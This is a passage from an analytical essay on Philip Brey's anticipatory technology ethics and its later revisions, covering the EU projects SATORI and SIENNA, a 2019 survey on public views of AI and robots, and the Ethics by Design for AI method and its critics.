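In 2012, Brey's ideal was a "systematic timed prediction" of future products. In a later handbook chapter, *Ethics of Emerging Technology* (2017), he said that reliable prediction is often impossible and that foresight should instead describe possible futures and plausible ones, meaning those whose likelihood is not negligible. Such descriptions can be useful even if they never come true. For example, knowing that people could make illegal weapons with advanced 3D printers is enough to identify a risk worth guarding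 against, and working through a mass switch to electric cars can show which later options depend on earlier decisions. Brey also thought that foresight was more reliable over one to five years than over thirty, especially when companies already had specific products in development. He said nobody could reliably know, for example, whether conscious robots with superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years.

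This is a fair reply to the complaint that ethicists treat possibilities as facts, as long as they keep their conclusions conditional. It is less convincing on the scarcity of ethical concern, because there are far more possible futures than ethicists can study, and choosing among them requires some judgement of how likely each one is. Brey's definition of a plausible future requires the same judgement.

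Brey wrote that nobody had yet thoroughly tested current foresight methods, so their reliability was hard to assess. He suggested that where good foresight is impossible, ethicists could use the approach of Ibo van de Poel, who treats the introduction of a technology as an experiment on society. In van de Poel's approach, whether the experiment is acceptable depends on conditions such as informing people properly and containing the hazards. Brey still called ATE the only anticipatory method that fully embraces foresight, though he described this as his "admittedly subjective opinion".

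### How other researchers revised the method

The most detailed report on using ATE is *From speculation to reality* (2023), by Umbrello, Bernstein and colleagues. They worked on TechEthos, an EU project that studied climate engineering, neurotechnology and digital extended reality, which includes virtual reality. They found that ATE made too little use of foresight, relied mainly on experts, lacked an account of how the time horizon affects the results, and focused on harms while neglecting benefits. They also found the boundaries between the three levels unclear, which made it hard to analyse such different fields in the same way.

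Umbrello and colleagues' version begins with a family of technologies that share a goal, then narrows to single technologies and techniques, and finally to specific uses. For instance, climate engineering is a family, carbon capture and storage is one of its technologies, and capturing carbon dioxide directly from the air at a particular industrial site is a use. They replaced likely futures with plausible ones, partly because calling something likely raises the question of who thinks so. They also brought in members of the public and studied familiar stories that influence how people judge a technology, such as "be careful what you wish for". The analysis ends with questions for designers, such as who profits when an extended-reality system changes its users' behaviour.

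Adding benefits is the best supported of these changes. ATE's identification stage checks whether a technology damages a value, but analysts cannot judge whether its burdens are fairly shared without also knowing who gains from it. Brey had already made the same change to plausible futures in 2017. The remedy for time horizons is the weakest. The article proposes analysing stories and accepting that some moral reasoning will remain obscure, but neither establishes how far ahead an analyst should look.

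Brey commented on a draft of the article, and Umbrello and colleagues present their version as a continuation of his method. They base their case for it on their experience in the project. They did not run the old and new versions side by side to see which finds more, and they name empirical evaluation as a next step.

### Matching the question to the technology's maturity

Eline de Jong of the University of Amsterdam proposes a different correction in *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025). De Jong argues that the right kind of ethical question depends on how far a technology has developed. Outcomes-oriented ethics, which includes ATE, examines how a technology will affect people. Meaning-oriented ethics examines the hopes and promises people attach to the technology, who is making them, and which concepts it may unsettle. Meaning-oriented ethics can begin earlier because people make these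 promises before the products exist.

De Jong links these approaches to technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale from NASA that runs from basic research to a product on the market. Meaning-oriented questions are the most suitable at levels 1 to 3. Questions about outcomes become increasingly useful at levels 4 to 6, when engineers have shown that the technology can work, and matter most at levels 7 to 9. De Jong credits Brey with a useful distinction between technology, artifact and application, but says Brey left its connection to stages of development implicit.

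That is mostly fair. Brey does say in his companion paper that ethical reflection may be "wholly speculative" during basic research and can be more concrete once engineers are designing actual devices. But under ATE, an analyst need not leave out the lower levels until then.

De Jong uses quantum technology as a test case, placing quantum computing and communication at levels 1 to 3 and quantum sensing between the middle and the top of the scale. Yet most of the ethical debate is about computing and communication, and much of it concerns their outcomes. This supports Nordmann's point about scarce attention, because the technology closest to use gets the least scrutiny.

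De Jong accepts an important exception for severe consequences, which may justify studying outcomes early if the expectations are realistic. For example, a large quantum computer could break the encryption that protects much of the world's data, and organisations are already preparing for that. But De Jong leaves the exact conditions for the exception to further research. Without those conditions, anyone can claim the exception to discuss a dramatic but distant scenario, which is the kind that most needs a limit.

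De Jong's doctoral thesis, *Technological Understanding and Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2026), adds that besides timing their work well, ethicists must understand what a technology can do and what people may use it for, though they do not need an engineer's knowledge of how to build it. The trade site Engineers Online reported in *Ethische vragen over nieuwe technologie moeten met ontwikkeling meegroeien* (2026) that de Jong wants people to ask ethical questions from the start but not to answer all of them immediately.

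The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* defends anticipation within a "technological horizon", roughly the futures that people can reliably envision from present capabilities and institutions. Like Brey's preference for short forecasts, this limit excludes the distant future to make anticipation more reliable.

### Forecasts that nobody has checked

In 2017 Brey described the ethics of emerging technology as still in its infancy, but by 2025 he thought it had reached adolescence. His short history of the field, *The Historical Development of Ethics of Emerging Technologies* (2025), starts from a 2005 article in which the philosopher James Moor called for better ethics for emerging technologies. In describing the field at that time, Brey repeats the complaints from his inaugural lecture and adds that it was fragmented and had little influence on policy. Since then,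 ethicists have turned to emerging technologies and developed methods for anticipating their effects, and governments and companies have begun to hire them. Brey concedes that the field is still partly fragmented, but concludes that it has met Moor's challenge.

In his history, Brey measures progress by methods, funding and influence rather than by whether the forecasts were right, though he includes some evidence on their accuracy. Moor had expected revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and neurotechnology. Brey calls this largely correct but adds that nanotechnology and neurotechnology have changed less than people anticipated. Many of the examples in his own 2012 papers came from nanotechnology. His lists of emerging technologies from 2012 and 2017 both leave out machine learning, even though he dates the AI revolution to the mid-2010s in his history. The lists were only examples, but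 the omission shows how easily a well-informed author can overlook the technology that turns out to matter most.

No published study appears to have compared an ATE forecast with what happened later, but the 2012 example of ambient intelligence is old enough for an informal comparison. Fridges that do the shopping are still rare, and companies came to profile people mainly through phones, apps and websites. The warning about devices that quietly observe people and remember what they do has proved much more accurate. It came from the technology level, where Brey relied on general features rather than forecasts of particular products. In this one case, the generic approach that he ranked second did better than the forecasts, though the privacy problem was easy to foresee because Langheinrich had already described it in 2001.

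## European projects and Ethics by Design for AI

Between 2014 and 2021, Brey coordinated two EU-funded projects, SATORI and SIENNA, that aimed to give ethics committees, funders and developers methods like his. SATORI produced a general procedure for ethical impact assessment, the process of judging the ethical consequences of a research or innovation project and deciding what to do about them. SIENNA and a related project, SHERPA, produced Ethics by Design for AI (EbD-AI), which turns moral values into tasks for the developers of an AI system. SATORI and SIENNA each involved more than a dozen organisations, so the results are not Brey's alone.

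### SATORI and ethical impact assessment

SATORI ran from January 2014 to September 2017 and had a budget of €3.7 million, according to the University of Twente. It aimed to develop common European standards for ethics assessment, the work that ethics committees and funders do when they judge a research plan. *Periodic Report Summary 3*, published on CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, lists 17 partners from 13 countries. They began by studying how different fields and countries assessed ethics, and produced 47 reports. They found that practices varied widely and that assessors in different places learned little from each other.

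In 2017 the partners published their framework in two parts through CEN, the European standards body. They called it the world's first "(pre-)standard" for ethics assessment. It is a workshop agreement, approved by the interested parties who took part, and is not an official CEN standard. CEN confirmed the first part, on ethics committees, in June 2023.

The second part, CEN's *Ethics assessment for research and innovation* (2017), sets out ethical impact assessment in six steps. The first is a threshold analysis. Someone answers nine questions about the project, such as whether it uses personal data, could harm the environment or could serve a military purpose, and scores each from 1 to 5 for likelihood and severity. If this reveals ethical issues, the team plans an assessment. It then identifies the project's possible impacts, evaluates them, and changes the design or makes recommendations.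 Finally, reviewers audit the work.

The middle steps resemble Brey's anticipatory technology ethics. SATORI mainly added rules about money, staff and supervision. An assessment should preferably take 1 to 10 per cent of a project's budget, and at most 20. A part-time research assistant can lead a small assessment, while a large one needs a full-time senior researcher or outside consultant. An independent body reviews the plan and checks any finding that a project raises no ethical issues.

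The rules for choosing the scale of an assessment don't cover a project with a single, very dangerous use, such as helping terrorists make a pathogen. A small assessment is for one or two ethically significant uses with a mild risk, and a large one is for five or more uses with at least one serious risk. A sensible reviewer would presumably demand a large assessment for such a project anyway.

By the end of SATORI, the University of Twente was using the project's standard as a model for restructuring its ethics committees, according to CORDIS. Brey has continued to work on the method, and 4TU.Ethics lists a forthcoming article by him on its theory and applications.

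### SIENNA and its survey of public opinion

SIENNA ran from October 2017 to March 2021 with a budget of €4.0 million. Its thirteen organisations came from Europe, the Americas, Africa and Asia, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*. They studied the ethical and human rights problems of human genomics, human enhancement (raising people's abilities above the normal range), and AI and robotics, then wrote guidelines for researchers and ethics committees. The results included an international code of conduct for sharing genomic data and *Ethical guidance for research with a potential for human enhancement* (Erden and Brey, 2021), which provided guidelines for a field that Brey said had none.

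SIENNA also paid the research company Kantar to survey public opinion by telephone. Kantar interviewed about 1,000 adults in each of 11 countries in March and April 2019. Seven were in the EU (France, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden), and the others were Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United States. *Public views on artificial intelligence and robots* (Hamlyn, Brey and colleagues, 2019) gives the average results, counting each country equally.

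| Question about robots and AI | Answers |
| --- | --- |
| Will they understand and communicate as well as people within 20 years? | 63% definitely or probably |
| Will they be able to replace professionals such as doctors and teachers within 20 years? | 53% likely, 45% unlikely |
| How different will they make your country in 20 years? | 31% completely, 49% somewhat |
| Will their use at work change the gap between rich and poor? | 61% wider, 11% narrower |
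| Will people have more or less control over their decisions? | 55% less, 13% more, 28% no change |
| Should robots in workplaces and public places look and behave like humans? | 29% in favour, 52% against |
| What will their overall impact on your country be? | 46% positive, 30% negative, 23% neutral |

Most people expected more inequality and less control over their lives, yet more were positive than negative overall. The Dutch were the most positive, at 61 per cent, and the French the most negative, at 43 per cent.

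Only 2 to 8 per cent of the people Kantar tried to reach took part in the survey, and they had about five minutes for the questions on AI. In a foreword, Brey warned against reading too much into the results and said they could inform policy questions but not answer them. The University of Twente's press release, *People prefer robots that look different from them* (2020), reported that 80 per cent expected AI and robotics to change their country "significantly", although most of that 80 per cent had chosen "somewhat different". The survey also took place more than three years before the release of ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of what people think now.

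### Brey's part in SHERPA and TechEthos

Brey was a partner in SHERPA and TechEthos but did not coordinate them. SHERPA studied the ethics of AI and big data from 2018 to 2021. Bernd Stahl of De Montfort University in England coordinated its 11 partners, according to SHERPA's *Shaping the ethical dimensions of smart information systems (SIS)* (2019). TechEthos came out of a funding call that CORDIS's *The ethics of technologies with high socio-economic impact* describes. The call was for a project to refine SIENNA's model and apply it to other technologies. Umbrello and colleagues revised Brey's anticipatory method as part of TechEthos.

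Within TechEthos, Brey helped develop the Societal Readiness Tool. Product developers use it to find ethical and social problems from the earliest stages and to judge for themselves how ready a product is for society. In *The TechEthos Societal Readiness Web Tool (SRT)*, Garofalo (2024) describes readiness as the degree to which people can trust a product to deliver its benefits in real conditions without breaching ethical principles or harming society. Brey and three colleagues published an article on the tool in *Technology in Society* in 2026.

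### How Ethics by Design entered EU research funding

The phrase "ethics by design" was already in use when Brey took it up. In 2019 the European Parliament said that any AI model in use should have ethics by design, but in Brey and Dainow's view nobody had worked out a full method. The SHERPA and SIENNA projects set out to produce one that year, with the European Commission's approval. Lundgren, Brey and colleagues (2019) wrote the first version for SHERPA, with one set of guidelines for developing AI and another for using it. Brey, Dainow and colleagues (2021) improved it for SIENNA.

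The Commission then asked for a version for applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027. The result was Dainow and Brey (2021), *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence*, dated 25 November 2021. Stahl was one of the reviewers. The published text still contains what look like two reviewers' comments, one beginning "Can we think of adding requirements on data trusts".

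Horizon Europe projects that use AI must meet the programme's ethical standards. Applicants work through a checklist of nine questions and must explain how the project will deal with any issue for which they answer yes. EbD-AI is a recommended way of meeting the standards, but the guidance describes it as "not mandatory", and a disclaimer adds that the document is not official EU guidance. SHERPA's *Shaping the Ethical Dimensions of Smart Information Systems* advertised a course with the statement that Horizon Europe projects using AI must comply with the principles of Ethics by Design, which could easily be misread as meaning that EbD-AI is mandatory.

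The ethics review was still running in March 2026, when Fernandez-Ranada presented it to participants (*Ethics Appraisal Procedure*, 2026). Brey's profile at 4TU.Ethics still describes EbD-AI as part of the review, though it is unclear whether the Commission has revised the 2021 guidance. Outside the programme, AI4People's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024) uses a definition in line with the guidance.

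Nobody appears to have published a measurement of whether EbD-AI improves AI systems. Brey told CORDIS, in *Placing ethics at the heart of emerging technologies*, that he expected "potentially hundreds" of research projects to use SIENNA's tools. In October 2021, Jansen, Henschke and colleagues acknowledged in *Ethics by Design and Research Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* that there were few actual use cases. Two training courses that month drew 39 and 31 people.

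### From values to tasks

A development team applies EbD-AI in five steps:

1. **Assessment:** The team checks the system's objectives against six values and reconsiders any objective that violates one of them.
2. **Instantiation:** It turns the values into characteristics that this particular system should have. These are the ethical requirements.
3. **Mapping:** It turns the requirements into specific actions, such as testing the data for bias.
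4. **Application:** It decides where each action belongs in its own way of working.
5. **Implementation:** It carries out the actions while building the system.

The six values are human agency (which covers autonomy, dignity and freedom), privacy and data governance, fairness, well-being (of individuals, society and the environment), transparency, and accountability and oversight. Brey and Dainow took the wording from the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI.

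Software teams organise their work in different ways, so the method uses a generic six-phase model of development, which each team matches to its own process. The guidance spreads 63 tasks over these phases.

| Phase | Tasks | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objectives | 2 | Ask the people whom the system will affect what problems they see |
| Requirements | 5 | Assess the ethical risks and plan how to reduce them |
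| High-level design | 21 | Include a spoken emergency stop in a voice-controlled system |
| Data collection and preparation | 6 | Test imported data for bias |
| Detailed design and development | 21 | Check the algorithms for bias |
| Testing and evaluation | 8 | Find out whether users know they are dealing with a machine |

Some tasks on the list will be irrelevant to a given system, and a team may need to add others. The guidance also sets stricter requirements when more is at stake. A system that approves personal loans must be able to explain every decision, while one that manages appointments needs less transparency.

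Transparency requires, among other things, that users know when they are interacting with AI, and this requirement shows how a value becomes a task. In the requirements phase, the team specifies that the system must have a way to tell them. In high-level design, it checks all the planned features for anything that people could mistake for a human. A label such as "chatbot" may not be enough, because some people do not know what the word means. During detailed design and development, the team designs and builds the notice, which might be a message or a form that users accept. In testing, it checks that the notice works and that users have understood it. If they have not, the team treats this as a bug and fixes it.

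### Tasks instead of philosophy

EbD-AI gives engineers set tasks instead of asking them to work out the ethics themselves. Brey and Dainow argue that most engineers have no training in ethical analysis but are used to following procedures for reliability or security. Engineers also make the decisions that determine what a system does, and they are more likely to consider ethics if it is part of their normal work. Adding an ethicist to the team would not be enough, because most ethicists don't know enough about AI development to tell engineers what to do.

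Brey and Dainow make an exception for "special" issues, which are peculiar to one system. "Routine" issues, such as biased data or the handling of personal information, turn up in almost every project and need little reflection. To find special issues, the team should assess the project's ethical impact early, preferably with an ethicist, and then discuss what to do.

This is a sensible division of labour, but it relies heavily on the early assessment. Brey's disclosive computer ethics aimed to find problems nobody had noticed, whereas a task list can only cover those its writers thought of. EbD-AI leaves the search for unnoticed problems mostly to the impact assessment, which the guidance only recommends, with an ethicist "if available", so a team in a hurry could do the routine tasks and skip the step most likely to reveal unforeseen problems.

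### Admitted limits and an outside critique

Brey and Dainow acknowledge that good design cannot guarantee good results, because people may use a system in ways that defeat its designers' intentions. This follows from Brey's earlier view that artifacts carry values only relative to their typical uses. The requirements are general, so each organisation has to decide what fairness, for example, means in its own product.

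They also answer three criticisms. One is that they chose the values in advance. They reply that the six have broad international support and that teams may add others, although they have worked out tasks only for these six. Another is that the method leaves too little room for reflection, and in response they point to the impact assessment and consultation with stakeholders.

The third complaint is that the method is too cumbersome. Brey and Dainow reply that a project may take several person-years, and that even half a per cent of this could come to weeks or months. But five person-years is about 1,100 working days, and half a per cent of that is only five and a half days, or roughly 40 minutes for each of the 63 tasks. SATORI's recommendation of 1 to 10 per cent of the budget was more realistic, and that was for impact assessment alone. Brey and Dainow's other reply, that a team has to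 learn the method only once, is better.

In *Designing Ethical A.I. Under the Current Socio-Economic Milieu* (2024), Giannis Perperidis welcomes the attention to design but argues that EbD-AI leaves philosophical, political and economic challenges unresolved. He asks whether the approach can meet them or needs to be replaced by another kind of ethics by design, built on different social and political assumptions.

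Economic incentives can make the guidance hard to follow. It tells developers not to proceed with a system whose aim is fundamentally incompatible with the values, but in a company, managers usually set the aim and may lose money if they drop it. The guidance calls for people with the authority to enforce ethical decisions, but in a small firm this role could fall part-time to a senior developer, who would have to overrule their own employer. Brey and his colleagues were aware of the wider issue. In the SHERPA report, Jansen and colleagues quote the political theorist Langdon Winner on how science, technology and corporate profit reinforce one another. But EbD-AI has no means of changing those incentives. The list of Brey's publications at 4TU.Ethics includes no reply to Perperidis, though he is preparing two new handbook chapters on Ethics by Design.

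### Final decisions and AI agents

One of the requirements under human agency has become harder to apply. Its strict form allows AI to give advice on important personal, moral or political matters but requires that a human always make the final decision. The softer Commission guidance forbids AI to make such decisions "autonomously and without human oversight and possibilities for redress", which seems to allow a system to decide if people supervise it and those affected can challenge the result.

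By 2026, people were using AI agents to carry out long tasks with little supervision. Much of this work, such as writing software, falls outside the rule. But suppose an employer has an agent read 500 job applications and pass the best ten to a manager. The manager formally makes the final decision about whom to hire, but the agent has already rejected the other 490 applicants. The strict rule would require someone to confirm each rejection, and a person who confirmed 490 in an afternoon would exercise little judgment. The softer rule is more workable in this case because the employer could check a sample and let rejected applicants request a human review.

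### Brey's public views on AI

In discussing AI in connection with SIENNA, Brey has focused on accountability and familiar harms. He told CORDIS that because AI can act by itself, "it can also do all the bad things that humans can do", such as controlling people, discriminating against them and violating their privacy. He then asked who is accountable when it does. In the University of Twente's press release on the survey, he said that growing dependence on machines could reduce people's autonomy, and that society could become unequal unless everyone has equal access to technology.

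Brey thinks general ethical guidelines are a useful first step but need support from specific tools, such as professional codes, research ethics rules and Ethics by Design. He does not address catastrophic risk from advanced AI in these remarks. In the works discussed here, he comes closest to it in his 2017 remark about superhuman robots. He was making a point about the limits of forecasting and did not say how dangerous he thinks such machines would be.
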